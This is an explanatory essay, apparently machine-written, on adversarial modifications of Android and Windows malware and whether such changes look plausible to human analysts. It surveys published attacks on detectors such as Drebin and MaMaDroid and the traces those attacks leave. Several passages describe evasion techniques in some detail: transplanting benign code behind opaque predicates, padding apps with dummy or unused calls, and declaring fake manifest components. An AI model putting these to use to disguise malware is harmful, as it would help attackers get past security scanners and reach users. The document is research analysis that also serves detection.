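# Whether adversarial changes to software look plausible to a human inspector, and why no automatic measure settles it

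## What adversarial changes to software are and who inspects them

An adversarial change to software is meant to make a machine-learning system misjudge a program while preserving what the program does. Much of the research concerns malware, where an attacker alters a malicious app until a classifier, a system trained to sort apps into malicious and benign, no longer catches it. A person may later open the same file and find the change odd, or not notice it at all. Researchers call a modified program plausible if it looks genuine and unmanipulated to whoever inspects it.

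### An app that sends text messages

Take an Android app that secretly sends text messages to expensive premium numbers. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, described a classifier for malicious apps that is simple enough to follow by hand. Drebin lists what an app contains, looks up a weight for each item, which it has learned from known malicious and benign apps, and adds up the weights. If the total exceeds a threshold, Drebin labels the app malicious. One malware family, FakeInstaller, hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends premium messages during installation. Its five heaviest features, averaged over the family, were these:

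| Feature | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| sendSMS | suspicious API call | 1.12 |
| SEND_SMS | requested permission | 0.84 |
| android.hardware.telephony | hardware component | 0.57 |
| sendTextMessage | restricted API call | 0.52 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | requested permission | 0.50 |

Together these weights come to 3.55. Suppose that the threshold is zero and that nothing else in the app counts. The attacker cannot remove the messaging code without losing the income from it, but can add features that Drebin associates with benign apps, which have negative weights. The app passes once the weights of the added features sum to less than −3.55. Arp and colleagues warned that an attacker might lower the score this way, by building benign features into a malicious app.

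An analyst who opens the altered app will still find the messaging code. Near it might be the settings screen of a news reader and the address of a weather service, though the app offers neither news nor weather. The analyst may decide that these don't belong, take them for leftovers from a library, or scroll past them. Drebin's score does not predict which of these will happen.

### The parts of an Android app

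An Android app comes as a compressed archive called an APK. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) divides the archive's contents into the manifest, the code and the resources, which are the images, screen layouts and text.

The manifest is a file in which the developer declares what an app contains and needs. According to Android Developers' *App manifest overview*, it must name the app's components (its screens, background services, receivers for system messages and data providers) and any hardware the app requires. It can also contain intent filters, which describe the kinds of request a component can handle. The manifest also lists permissions. To send text messages, for example, an app needs a line requesting SEND_SMS, and without the permission the attempt fails. On newer versions of Android the user can refuse some permissions while the app is running, but the developer must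 still declare them all in the manifest.

An API call is an instruction in the app's code that requests an operating system service, such as sending a message or reading the phone's identification number. An app's permissions should match its API calls, but an app may request a permission that its code never uses. It may also contain protected calls for which it never requested permission, which Arp and colleagues read as a possible sign that the malware uses an exploit to get around the permission system.

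Developers write the code in Java or Kotlin, and build tools compile it into bytecode, compact instructions for a machine. A disassembler turns bytecode into smali, a text form that a person can read slowly, with instructions such as loading a string into register 5 or calling a method with registers 0 and 5. A decompiler reconstructs something close to the original Java, usually without the developer's names and comments.

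### Feature space and problem space

Drebin works on a row of about 545,000 zeros and ones rather than on the app itself. Each position stands for a feature that occurred somewhere in Drebin's collection of apps, and it holds a one if the app contains that feature. Four of the eight groups of features come from the manifest and four from the disassembled code. Numerical descriptions like this make up the feature space, and the working programs from which a tool computes them make up the problem space. A feature mapping φ takes a program z to its vector x = φ(z).

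An attacker can easily change the feature vector by turning a zero into a one. But *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out that a feature vector can't be run. The attacker needs a program that has the changed vector, and φ can't be reversed to produce one.

Part of the reason is that φ discards information. An app that sends one message and an app that sends messages from a hundred places in its code both get a 1 in the same position, and the vector doesn't record the order of the calls or who receives the messages. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes feature extraction as often lossy in this sense. Many programs can therefore have the same vector. There are also vectors that no program can have. For example, Drebin has one feature for requesting SEND_SMS and another for both requesting and using it, so no app can produce a vector with a 0 for the first and a 1 for the second.

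An attacker can often calculate how an image classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly. The same calculation doesn't work on software, because a program either contains a given call or does not, and feature extraction gives no derivative linking the score to a line of code.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, wrote down what happens when an attacker tries anyway. The altered program z′ has the vector

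φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η stands for the side-effect features, meaning everything else that had to change to keep the program valid and realistic. To add one API call, the attacker must also supply valid arguments and bring in the code that the call depends on, and these leave marks of their own in the vector. The marks can push the score either way, and in software the attacker generally cannot compute their exact effect beforehand.

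The same paper proves that a successful change to the program exists only if a successful change to the vector exists. It also proves that a successful change to the vector guarantees one to the program if the attacker has program transformations that can produce every permitted change to the vector exactly. Attackers on images come close to meeting this condition because they can change each pixel independently, but attackers on software usually don't.

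Side-effect features matter to a human inspector because they correspond to real code and manifest entries, which a person can see. Scano and colleagues give an example in which the attacker wanted to plant a single web address. The tool copied in the whole class that contained the address, along with an unrelated stub of Android's telephony manager.

Researchers disagree about how much the side effects hinder an attacker. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defences, reports from preliminary experiments that they did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of Drebin's feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues, working with about 170,000 apps, produced an evasive variant of every detected malicious app that their tool could process without an error. Scano and colleagues think such figures overstate the attacks' success. They argue that copying large pieces of code often makes the rebuilding of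 the app fail, and that earlier tests mostly checked that the altered app installed and started, which is weak evidence that a malicious routine in the background still works. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves described their emulator run as no more than a smoke test. Scano and colleagues are promoting an attack of their own, which is a reason for some caution, but their objection is sound because an altered app that has lost its function does not meet the definition of an adversarial modification.

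### Kinds of inserted code

Since removing code risks breaking the program, many attacks add material instead, and four terms recur in descriptions of it.

A no-op is inserted code that has no effect on what the program does, such as an API call whose result nothing uses. Dead code can never run, and cleaning tools can delete it when they recognise it. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the author has fixed in advance but is hard for an analysis tool to work out. If it guards dead code, the tool cannot tell that the code is dead and leaves it in place. Software transplantation means copying a working piece of one program, along with what it depends on, into another.

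Pierazzi and colleagues combined several of these. They transplanted pieces of benign apps into malicious ones and put each piece behind a condition that is always false, so that it appears in the feature vector but never runs. Everything in the result except these conditions came from real apps, so an inspector who reads a transplanted piece on its own sees code that an ordinary developer wrote.

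### Who inspects software, and what they see

A malware analyst usually has the compiled app but no source code, so the analyst reads smali or decompiled code, along with reports of what the app did when it ran in a monitored environment. Arp and colleagues mention Smali and Androguard as common tools for taking an app apart, and TaintDroid and DroidScope as systems for watching one run. The two kinds of evidence expose different alterations. A no-op call executes, so it can appear in a record of the app's calls. Dead code added as a disguise never executes, so the behaviour report shows only the original malware, and an analyst has to read the code to find the disguise.

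An app-store reviewer sees an app as a product, with a description, a set of screens and a list of permissions. In its account of app safety in 2025, Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and uses generative AI models to help a human review team find complex malicious patterns. It does not say how many apps the reviewers open.

A store reviewer is well placed to see when the permissions in an app's code contradict its description. Google's *Declare permissions for your app* explains that a developer who requests a high-risk permission, such as SMS access, may have to complete a declaration form and wait for approval. Google's policy on SMS and call-log data limits access to apps that are the phone's default handler for messages, calls or the assistant, and to functions essential to the app's main purpose. In the wording that XDA Developers quoted, the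 main purpose is the feature that the app's description documents and promotes most prominently. A request for SEND_SMS is therefore unremarkable in a messaging app, but in a torch app it is an out-of-scope permission, one for which the stated purpose gives no reason. Google says it kept over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025, though that figure does not separate careless developers from malicious ones.

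Code reviewers work earlier in a program's life. They are colleagues of the programmer or maintainers of an open-source project, and they read source code with its names and comments intact. A list of changes marks the lines the author added or removed, so reviewers don't have to search for the new code, whereas an analyst may have to find one foreign class among thousands. Reviewers check whether the change does what its author claims and nothing else. The machine-learning system under attack may also be different. For example, the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues includes an attack on software that guesses who wrote a piece of source code, and a survey of developers tested that attack's plausibility.

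### Looking harmless, looking unaltered, looking ordinary

An inspector who calls a program "suspicious" may mean that it seems to do harm, that somebody seems to have tampered with it, or that the code is written strangely. Discussions of adversarial programs often conflate these judgements, although an inspector can make one of them about a file without making the others.

What a program appears to do can make it look more or less harmful than it is, even when no one has modified it to evade detection. Most of Drebin's false alarms were benign apps that used text messaging and read sensitive data, and often had few other features to make them look benign. Drebin also missed many members of a malware family called Gappusin, which mainly downloads other malware and so has few malicious features of its own.

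Whether a program looks unaltered is a question about its history. A message-sending trojan that its author wrote from scratch can look untampered with and obviously harmful, while an honest app that includes half of an unused library may look altered but harmless. The question also requires specifying which earlier version the program is compared with. Members of the FakeInstaller family, for example, are already modified copies of popular apps before anyone tries to get them past a classifier, so an analyst could notice the first alteration and miss the second.

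Researchers use the term "naturalness" for how closely the form of code resembles what programmers usually write. A transplanted piece of code can be natural line by line and still not belong in the app that contains it. Obfuscated code, which a developer has deliberately made hard to read, looks unnatural, but honest firms use obfuscation to protect their work. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation in their attack because it might make the apps more suspicious.

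Plausibility is closest in meaning to looking unaltered. Pierazzi and colleagues call an app plausible if it resembles a real, functioning Android app, and real Android apps include malware. An analyst can therefore identify an altered trojan as a trojan within a minute and still take it for a genuine app. These judgements are distinct, so evidence about one does not carry over to another. Programmers who say that code seems handwritten are judging its form, and an app store that refuses an SMS permission is judging the risk of harm, but neither judgement shows whether anyone noticed an alteration.

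## How plausibility is defined and whether an attack needs it

Pierazzi and colleagues made plausibility one of four conditions an attack on software must meet. Later attack papers start from their list, but not all of them keep every condition. In 2026, *REPLICANT*, which trains a program to choose which pieces of benign code to insert, repeated all four. Scano and colleagues kept two and argued that plausibility should not be a strict requirement.

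### The four conditions

| Condition | Symbol | Requirement | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | 𝒯 | The attacker makes only changes that are feasible on a real program | The attacker's own tools |
| Preserved semantics | Υ | The altered program behaves like the original | Automated tests |
| Plausibility | Π | The altered program looks genuine | People, typically |
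| Robustness to preprocessing | Λ | Routine cleaning does not undo the change | Ordinary analysis tools |

The abstract of the 2025 journal version calls the last condition "absent artifacts". The older name refers to withstanding tools that clean up a program before classification. The newer one suggests that the alteration leaves no traces, and people can notice traces too. For example, a cleaning tool might delete a no-op API call that an analyst might also find odd. The original formulas separate the two conditions, because Λ contains automatic operations and Π contains judgements.

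The attacker has to solve this problem:

minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) over all sequences T in 𝒯

subject to

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every τ in Υ

π(T(z)) = 1 for every π in Π

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

Here z is the original program and T is a sequence of changes, so T(z) is the altered program. Its feature vector is again x + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η is the side effects. The function f_t measures how far the classifier is from assigning the program to the target class t, which for malware is "benign". The attack succeeds once f_t falls below zero. In the FakeInstaller example, where the threshold is zero, f_t starts at 3.55.

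The other three lines restrict the choice of T. Each τ is an automated test that observes how both programs behave and requires the results to match. Each π returns 1 for a plausible program and 0 for an implausible one. Each A is a cleaning operation, which must leave the altered program as it is. (Taken literally, this would rule out any app that already contained removable code before the attacker touched it. The authors presumably have only the inserted code in mind.)

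Suppose that T copies the settings screen of a news reader into the premium-message app and puts it behind a condition that is always false. The screen's benign features bring f_t below zero. A test τ runs both versions and shows that they send the same messages. A cleaning tool A does not detect that the screen can never open, so it leaves the screen in. Somebody still has to look at the app to judge π.

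An altered app either passes or fails π, but its score can always go lower. If two apps both pass, the one with the lower score is therefore the better solution under the formula, even if an analyst puzzled over it for an hour and accepted the other at a glance. An attacker gains nothing in this problem by making an app more plausible than it needs to be.

A search procedure may also try too many combinations of changes for an analyst to judge each one, so Pierazzi and colleagues used rules of thumb instead. Early trials had produced apps with too many permissions, so they let each transplanted piece add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They inserted the new code where it would keep the complexity of the app's components even, and varied its exact position so that an analyst would not find a pattern. These rules are sensible guesses about what an analyst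 would notice, but the search never checks them against an analyst's judgment.

### What the definition leaves open

Under the definition, a program that passes every test in Π looks to a human being like a valid member of the data distribution. Pierazzi and colleagues do not specify who this person is, which tools they have or how long they may look. The person could be a store reviewer who opens the app for two minutes or an analyst who spends a day on the decompiled code. The same file could easily pass with the reviewer and fail with the analyst.

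A yes-or-no test also hides how close the verdict was. If 30 of 100 analysts find an app suspicious, someone has to choose a threshold to turn their answers into a single 0 or 1. Treating each analyst as a separate test doesn't help, because the app must pass all of them, so whether it counts as plausible would depend on the size of the panel. If each analyst independently accepts the app with probability 0.9, it gets past a panel of ten only about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

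A test of plausibility uses only T(z), while a test of semantics compares T(z) with z. Leaving out z suits an analyst who has never seen the original, but not a code reviewer who has a list of the changes. It also prevents the definition from separating suspicion caused by the alteration from suspicion the malware would have aroused anyway. To separate them, an experimenter could show the unaltered malware to a comparable group of analysts and compare how often each group became suspicious.

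Plausibility also depends on which distribution the program should belong to. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps, so a trojan that looks like a trojan is a valid member of it. But they compared their altered apps only with benign apps, and a trojan could look completely unaltered and still fail that comparison. The phrase "valid member" covers both standards, so a reader who sees an app described as plausible cannot tell which one it met.

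Later papers have reworded the condition, and the wording affects how hard it is to meet. According to *REPLICANT*, an altered sample should appear realistic on manual inspection. Scano and colleagues say it should be inconspicuous to both users and analysts. Users see an app's screens and behaviour, so they have almost no way to notice an attack that inserts only dead code, which never runs, but analysts might still notice it.

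Pierazzi and colleagues also compiled a comparison of eleven attacks, with an entry for what each one offered as plausibility. The following selection gives an idea of the range:

| Object under attack | What counted as plausibility |
|---|---|
| Images | The change is too small for a person to perceive |
| Audio | The added noise resembles background noise |
| Text | The edits are small, and a user study checked them |
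| Source code, to mislead a guess about its author | Developers in a survey judged the code |
| PDF malware | A reader program can still open the file |
| Windows malware, by its sequence of API calls | The added calls raise no errors |
| Android malware (Pierazzi and colleagues) | The inserted code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |

According to the comparison, nobody explicitly considered plausibility for another Windows attack. Only the entries for text and source code mention asking people. The entries for PDF and Windows malware describe tests of whether the file works, which a file full of obvious padding could pass. Two attacks can therefore both be called plausible without having met a common standard.

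### Testing behaviour and testing appearance

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so preserved semantics is undecidable in general. In practice, researchers can approximate the check with tests of increasing strictness.

Scano and colleagues did this with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. They first repaired two faults that had stopped its altered apps from running. After the repairs, all 100 altered apps passed a smoke test, and none of a sample of 50 produced a fatal error when run. Finally, they ran the original and altered versions on a phone, recorded their calls to sensitive parts of Android, and rejected any altered app that missed a call the original had made. Their results table lists 32 of the 50 as passing, although their text says 38. On either figure, at least 12 apps that had passed the weaker tests failed this one.

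The recording tool can fail too. Scano and colleagues tested 50 apps modified by their own attack, and they attribute two of the four failures to the tool. Apart from such faults, an app that no longer makes a call has changed its behaviour regardless of who runs the test, so a better test can measure that change more accurately.

Judgements of plausibility do not form a scale of this kind. If an analyst with a full day rejects an app that a colleague accepted in two minutes, both may be right, because the analyst judged whether the app passes a day's inspection and the colleague judged whether it passes a two-minute one. An attacker who expects only the short inspection has no reason to care about the longer one. More effort by the tester does not bring the verdict closer to the app's true plausibility, because the definition sets no true value independent of the tests chosen.

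### The claim that real code is plausible by construction

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their method of altering apps guarantees plausibility "by construction", and they did not ask analysts to judge the results. Each transplanted slice contains the code that produces the wanted feature, the statements that prepare its parameters and the functions it calls. They contrasted this with attacks that insert calls unconnected to the rest of the program.

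This kind of completeness supports a claim about each slice read by itself. But the plausibility claim is about the whole app, and no step in the method checks whether the inserted code fits the app's purpose.

The phrase "by construction" also makes the claim sound more certain than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues use the same phrase for preserved semantics, where the argument is close to a deduction because code that never runs cannot change what the program does. But Scano and colleagues found in tests that many apps no longer behaved as before. They blame the added conditions, which can block calls the original app would have made. For plausibility, the premise that the code is real does not imply anything about what an analyst will conclude, so the claim needs evidence from analysts even more.

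The opaque predicates that guard the slices are the one exception Pierazzi and colleagues name to their rule of inserting only real code. In their simplified example, a method fills a list with random true-or-false values, combines them in a loop, and opens a screen only if this produces a result that practically never occurs. The conditions differ from copy to copy so that they do not share a fingerprint, and the team confirmed that a standard program optimiser did not remove them. This is evidence that the predicates resist tools, but an analyst who reads the decompiled method might still wonder why opening a screen depends on dozens of random values.

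In practice the exception is wider. When the donor app has no code that opens a screen, the tool adapts a short opening routine from another benign app. The transplantation software also adds its own code. The telephony-manager stub that Scano and colleagues found has a method that only raises an error labelled "Stub!". After repair, the attack on average changed 913.5 components per app and made the file about 24% larger, which gives an inspector more chances to find something odd but also more to read.

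Before Scano and colleagues repaired the faults in the original software, it built only 4 of 100 apps for the attack on Drebin when they ran it, and none of the four ran properly. An app that does not run properly does not resemble a functioning Android app, so it fails the definition of plausibility that the attack is supposed to satisfy by construction. The versions of the supporting tools affected the outcome, so Pierazzi and colleagues may have had a setup in which more of their apps worked, but their smoke test could not have shown whether the apps worked.

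As further evidence, Pierazzi and colleagues compared summary statistics for the altered apps with those for benign apps. The vast majority of altered apps fell within a band that covers 99.7% of benign apps, but a band this wide excludes only the most extreme values. The comparison also takes one statistic at a time, so it cannot detect when two ordinary pieces of code do not belong in the same app. The researchers call the comparison a qualitative check.

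*REPLICANT* (2026), whose team includes Pierazzi and Cavallaro from the original paper, repeats the argument that transplanted pieces are plausible by construction because they come from real applications. The original paper presented this as a conclusion from its method, but *REPLICANT* states it in the background section and treats it as a premise. The introduction lists five sets of experiments, with 379,680 attack evaluations in total. They test how often the attack fools classifiers, how well a learned strategy transfers to other classifiers, and how far defenders can harden their systems and keep them hardened over time. None of the five is a test with human inspectors.

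### Whether an attacker has to fool a person

Scano and colleagues raise three objections to requiring plausibility. They argue that evading a detector and fooling a person are different goals, that nobody has tested the claim of plausibility on people, and that opaque predicates are themselves a form of obfuscation.

To support the point about goals, Scano and colleagues cite research on images by Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that they could find "no compelling example where imperceptibility is required". An attacker who wants a classifier to pass an image usually doesn't need to hide the change from people. Scano and colleagues argue that an altered app may likewise only have to get past the detector.

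Their own experiments show that an attack can reduce detection by commercial scanners even when no one has tried to make the altered apps look natural. Their tool renames parts of the app to meaningless strings, encrypts web addresses and disguises API calls, all of which an analyst could notice. They submitted altered versions of 100 apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners. On average, the share of scanners that raised an alarm fell from 27% for the original apps to 13% for the altered ones. Signing the original apps with a new certificate, without other changes, lowered it to 22%, so most of the effect came from the alterations.

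The comparison with images is weakened by the difference between imperceptibility and plausibility. A change is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered object from the original, while a plausible object may look different as long as it seems genuine. One of the attacks in the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues fools face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, which bystanders can see but must take for ordinary glasses. Gilmer and colleagues' remark, as Scano and colleagues quote it, concerns imperceptibility, so it does not show that attackers can do without plausibility.

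Whether they can depends on where in the process people are involved. If a scanner on a phone makes the decision alone, the attacker only has to get past the scanner. Many organisations, however, put a person behind the detector, as Google does with its review team. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because where analysts look only at files the detector has flagged, a file that evades the detector never reaches them, and its plausibility doesn't matter.

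People may still come across such a file when they inspect a sample of the files that the detector passed, or when a user complains about charges on a phone bill. Scanners may also disagree, and somebody may then have to decide which result to trust. A detection rate of 13% on VirusTotal, for example, means that about nine scanners still flagged a typical altered app. In these situations, people will catch an implausible app sooner than a plausible one.

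Pierazzi and colleagues warn of "adversarial-malware as a service", in which an attacker produces thousands of altered apps. An analyst who recognises the marks left by the tool in one app can look for them in the rest. Plausibility would then matter more for how long an evasion method stays useful than for any single evasion, although neither side in the dispute has measured this.

Nobody has tested whether transplanted Android code looks plausible to people. The objection that no earlier work has tested plausibility on people is too broad, because the survey of developers did. However, that survey concerned source code, which malware analysts seldom have, so it cannot replace the missing test.

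Scano and colleagues are right that Pierazzi and colleagues treat obfuscation inconsistently. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided it, but they describe their own opaque predicates as obfuscated conditions. Still, a few guarded entry points are less conspicuous than a fully obfuscated app. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation mainly because antivirus companies often classify obfuscated or packed files as malicious for that reason alone. This largely concerns how companies label files, and it provides little evidence about what an analyst would think on reading the code.

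It is also unclear which of the two attacks a person would find more suspicious. With full knowledge of the classifier, the attack by Scano and colleagues changed an average of 8.6 components per app and increased the file size by only 0.17%. The repaired transplantation attack changed about a hundred times as many components. Scano and colleagues' attack therefore leaves far fewer changes to find, but they may look stranger. Settling this would require a test in which analysts inspect apps altered by each attack, along with unaltered ones.

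The two positions are closer than they seem. Scano and colleagues say only that plausibility should not be a strict requirement, and in 2023 three members of their team proposed a score for how visible inserted code is. The formula of Pierazzi and colleagues is also compatible with their view, because it requires the altered program to pass every test in Π, and every program does so if Π is empty. An attacker who faces only automatic scanners can leave Π empty, but one who expects an analyst has to include a test that resembles the analyst's inspection. A claim of plausibility is therefore informative to a defender only if it comes with a description of who inspected the program, with which tools and for how long.

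## What gives manipulation away in published attacks

Until someone tests altered apps on analysts, the best evidence of what an analyst could notice is the altered code that researchers have published in their papers and other researchers' comments on it. Some signs of manipulation recur in this code, such as a call repeated many times or an unused permission. Each has a technical cause, and most also have an innocent explanation.

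The researchers who described these marks were not neutral inspectors, because they knew which lines the attacker had added. Several, including Pierazzi and colleagues and Scano and colleagues, were also presenting their own attacks as improvements. A printed example shows perhaps a dozen lines, sometimes with the inserted ones in colour, while an analyst opens an app with thousands of classes. The examples show that manipulation can leave visible marks, but these papers did not measure how often an analyst would find them.

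### Repeated identical calls

Drebin records only whether an app contains a call, so an attacker gains nothing by adding the same call twice, but repetition helps against a detector that counts calls. *Android HIV* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) attacked both Drebin and MaMaDroid, an Android detector that sorts each call by the code that makes it and the code that receives it. In its coarser setting, MaMaDroid distinguishes 11 families of code, including Android's own code and the app developer's code. For each family, it calculates the share of outgoing calls that goes to every family, and it uses these shares as its features.

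Suppose that a family makes a calls in all and that aᵢ of them go to family i. If the attacker adds ω more calls to family i, the share rises from aᵢ/a to

(aᵢ + ω) / (a + ω)

If 10 calls out of 100 go to family i, the attacker must add 80 calls to that family to raise its share to 50%, or 800 to raise it to 90%. The detector uses only the number of calls, so the added calls can all be identical.

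Chen and colleagues' tool added a class with an empty method and called that method as often as the calculation required. It gave the class a package name resembling one of Android's own, because MaMaDroid assigns code to a family by its name. A person reading the decompiled app would find repeated calls to an empty method, in a class that looks like part of Android but comes with the app.

A programmer who wants to do something 80 times normally writes a loop, or at least passes different values each time or keeps the results. Legitimate apps do contain long runs of similar calls, for example in generated code that fills a table or lays out a screen, but those calls usually have different arguments, and they have an effect. Soi, Maiorca and colleagues (2023), in *Can you See me?*, describe repeated calls to do-nothing functions as "easily recognizable". They offer no test of this judgement,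 but it is hard to dispute for an analyst who has already found the calls.

A simple program can also find the pattern by counting identical calls and checking whether the method they lead to is empty. Chen and colleagues considered a filter that ignores any supposed Android function missing from the official development kit. They expected this to stop most of their disguised calls, but pointed out that some legitimate packages, such as Google's Firebase, are also missing from the kit and come with the app. An attacker could put an empty method in such a package.

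To get past such a filter, they tried a version of the attack that adds calls to a real Android function, which writes to the system log, and gives it an empty message each time. They ran it in a cautious setting, which stops soon after the app passes, and in a confident setting, which pushes the app further towards "benign". The table gives the share of malware that evaded each of four classifiers and the average number of calls added per app.

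| Classifier | Cautious: evaded | Cautious: calls added | Confident: evaded | Confident: calls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 22% | 50 | 59% | 2,021 |
| Support vector machine | 18% | 30 | 64% | 281 |
| Nearest neighbour | 29% | 24 | 53% | 671 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 28% | 25 | 45% | 824 |

An analyst is far more likely to come across 2,021 empty log messages than 50. Chen and colleagues call the additional insertions trivial because a script does the work, but this applies only to the attacker's effort. The tool also put the messages in the routine that opens the app's first screen, where an analyst may well begin reading.

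Repetition is still an unreliable sign. When the attacker knew the most about MaMaDroid and used the disguised calls to an empty method, 96% of the malware evaded the support vector machine with an average of two added calls per app, too few to form a noticeable pattern. Across the experiments, the attack added an average of 814 calls in MaMaDroid's finer setting, which distinguishes 340 packages, and 35 in the coarser one, which distinguishes 11 families. The number of repeated calls therefore depends heavily on which detector the attacker targeted, and an analyst usually doesn't know that.

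Chen and colleagues conceded that so many dummy calls might make an app look suspicious. To investigate, they ran the attack on benign apps to try to make the detector label them malicious, and succeeded with about 20%. They concluded that the added calls have only a slight effect on benign apps. But the experiment measured a classifier's response, and a person looking at 800 identical lines might respond differently.

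### Calls that accomplish nothing

In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues attacked Windows malware detectors that examine the sequence of API calls a program makes while it runs. Their attack only adds calls. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) explains that removing calls safely would require studying each malicious program by hand. The added calls must not disturb the malware, so they have no effect or an irrelevant one.

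The detectors cut the sequence of calls into windows and raise an alarm if any window looks malicious, so the attack adds calls to each window until it passes. It picks a position at random and inserts the call that it estimates will move the score furthest towards "benign", whatever the program is doing at that point. An analyst reading the behaviour report might see a program try to open a file that does not exist while it is encrypting documents.

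One failed call is weak evidence of manipulation, because many ordinary programs look for an optional settings file and carry on if there is none. A long series of unrelated failed calls is harder to explain.

A program can easily filter out failed calls and calls with invalid arguments, such as a reference to a file that the malware never opened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used valid arguments, for example by writing to a temporary file. Such a call runs correctly and reports success, which makes it much harder to detect, according to *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*. To expose it, a tool would have to establish that nothing ever uses the temporary file, but legitimate programs also leave unused temporary files behind.

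Pierazzi and colleagues think defenders could still catch these calls because the attack relies on a fixed set of tricks, such as reading zero bytes. A defender who knows the tricks can search for them or remove calls that performed no real task. This is reasonable, but they did not build the filter. Rosenberg and colleagues note that detectors that check the calls' arguments tend to be 4 to 10 times slower. An analyst with a single suspicious file can accept the delay. But some programs in Rosenberg and colleagues' collection made millions of calls, so the analyst would need a tool to pick out the odd ones.

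The method used to insert calls may be easier to spot than the calls themselves. A Windows program contains a table with the addresses of the system functions it uses. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that the attack patches this table so that calls go through code added to the program. They expect several redirected calls to look suspicious immediately, because malware authors already use this technique. A tool can check where each address leads. Some security and copy-protection products also redirect calls, so a patched table suggests that someone has interfered with the program but is weak evidence that they wanted to fool a classifier.

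### Calls whose result nothing uses

On Android, an attacker can add a call without running it, since Drebin only searches the code for the call's name. In the example Chen and colleagues published, the added method requests access to Android's phone service and returns without using it, and no other part of the app calls the method. When the attacker knew the most about Drebin, an average of 3.5 such additions per app was enough for 99% of the malware to evade it. An analyst would have far fewer traces to find than in the attack on MaMaDroid.

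Scano and colleagues' own attack leaves a similar pattern. Their tool injects only calls that take no arguments, because supplying arguments could cause errors. In their example, a condition with a fixed outcome skips a call that returns the ID of the process making a request, and nothing would use the result even if the call ran. An analyst who found a class full of such calls might notice that the functions have nothing in common except that they take no arguments.

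Pierazzi and colleagues call additions like these "orphaned", because the rest of the program does not support them, and propose transplantation as the remedy. But an unused result is a weaker sign of manipulation than the word suggests, because Java programmers constantly ignore results. For example, the usual instruction for adding an item to a list returns a yes-or-no value that hardly anyone reads. A checking tool therefore needs a list of functions that are pointless to call unless the program uses their result, such as one that only looks up a number. With that list, the check is routine program analysis.

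Methods that nothing calls present a similar difficulty. Soi and colleagues treat them as a warning sign, since a finished product does not normally contain redundant functions. But many legitimate apps include a whole library to use a few of its functions. An automatic check also wrongly flags some methods that are in use, because Android itself calls some methods when an event occurs, and a program can construct a method's name while running and then call it. Scano and colleagues argue that these complications make automatic removal error-prone, and say that no machine-learning malware detector so far includes it. Mistakes do less harm in a tool that only shows the code to an analyst than in one that deletes it.

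### Explicit no-ops

Processors and virtual machines have an instruction that does nothing, called a no-op. An attacker can insert it almost anywhere to change the sequence of instructions without changing what the program does. Soi and colleagues cite earlier work in which explicit no-ops got malware past scanners that search for known patterns. They tested their own attacks on a detector that learns from the sequence of instruction codes.

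A genuine Android app can contain a single no-op instruction. Android's bytecode rules require build tools to insert one as a spacer directly before certain data tables, such as those for multi-way branches, when the table would otherwise start at the wrong position. Soi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, as far as they know, genuine apps contain none, which would make even one no-op proof of manipulation. Long series of no-ops are better evidence, because a developer is very unlikely to produce them by accident.

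Explicit no-ops are the easiest of the marks to check, because a tool can list every one in an app and ignore the spacers. An attacker who expects any inspection therefore has a motive to avoid them. Soi and colleagues mention substitutes from earlier attacks, such as arithmetic whose result does not matter or an instruction that assigns a variable its own value. These look more like ordinary code at a glance. A programmer can also leave a pointless assignment behind after an edit, so an analyst who finds one has less reason to suspect an attack.

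### Components with random names and no code

Li and Li studied attacks on malware detectors, and defences against them, in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020). Scano and colleagues examined the paper's attack, which they call ADE, and printed part of a manifest it had altered. The app appears to be a home-screen launcher. Besides the app's genuine main screen, the manifest declares two others, R345678shgd and A2b6bdaa4, but the app contains no code for either. One has an empty label, and the other has an intent filter that lets other apps use it to display content.

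An attack leaves such entries because a detector that reads the manifest may not check whether the declared code exists. The random names are unlikely to match any name the detector has learned from benign apps. In the second entry, the attacker presumably wanted to add the intent filter, which has to belong to a component.

An analyst has a good chance of noticing meaningless names in the manifest, because it is much shorter than the code and the names around them are readable. But such names alone are also common in legitimate apps, because developers use tools that shorten or disguise names. The style of the name may help a little. When Scano and colleagues' tool disguises a call, it creates a method named with 16 random letters, and in their example it puts the method into a class called "e". Shortening tools typically produce names like "e", so the long name looks as if it came from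 another tool.

The missing code is better evidence than the name, and a simple program can find it by reporting every component in the manifest that has no matching class in the code. A mismatch can be innocent here too. A developer may have deleted a screen and forgotten its manifest entry, or the app may unpack or download part of its code only when it runs. In the second case, many components are likely to lack visible code, so the explanation would be a poor fit for two isolated entries with random names.

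Scano and colleagues object to ADE's entries because the app may fail if something tries to open a screen that does not exist. Their tool marks the injected screens as disabled, so Android never opens them. This makes the attack more reliable but no less visible. Their printed example has the same two random names, still with no code behind them, and adds a setting that an analyst can read. Honest developers sometimes disable a component until the app needs it, but they have to supply its code.

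### Permissions that the app never uses

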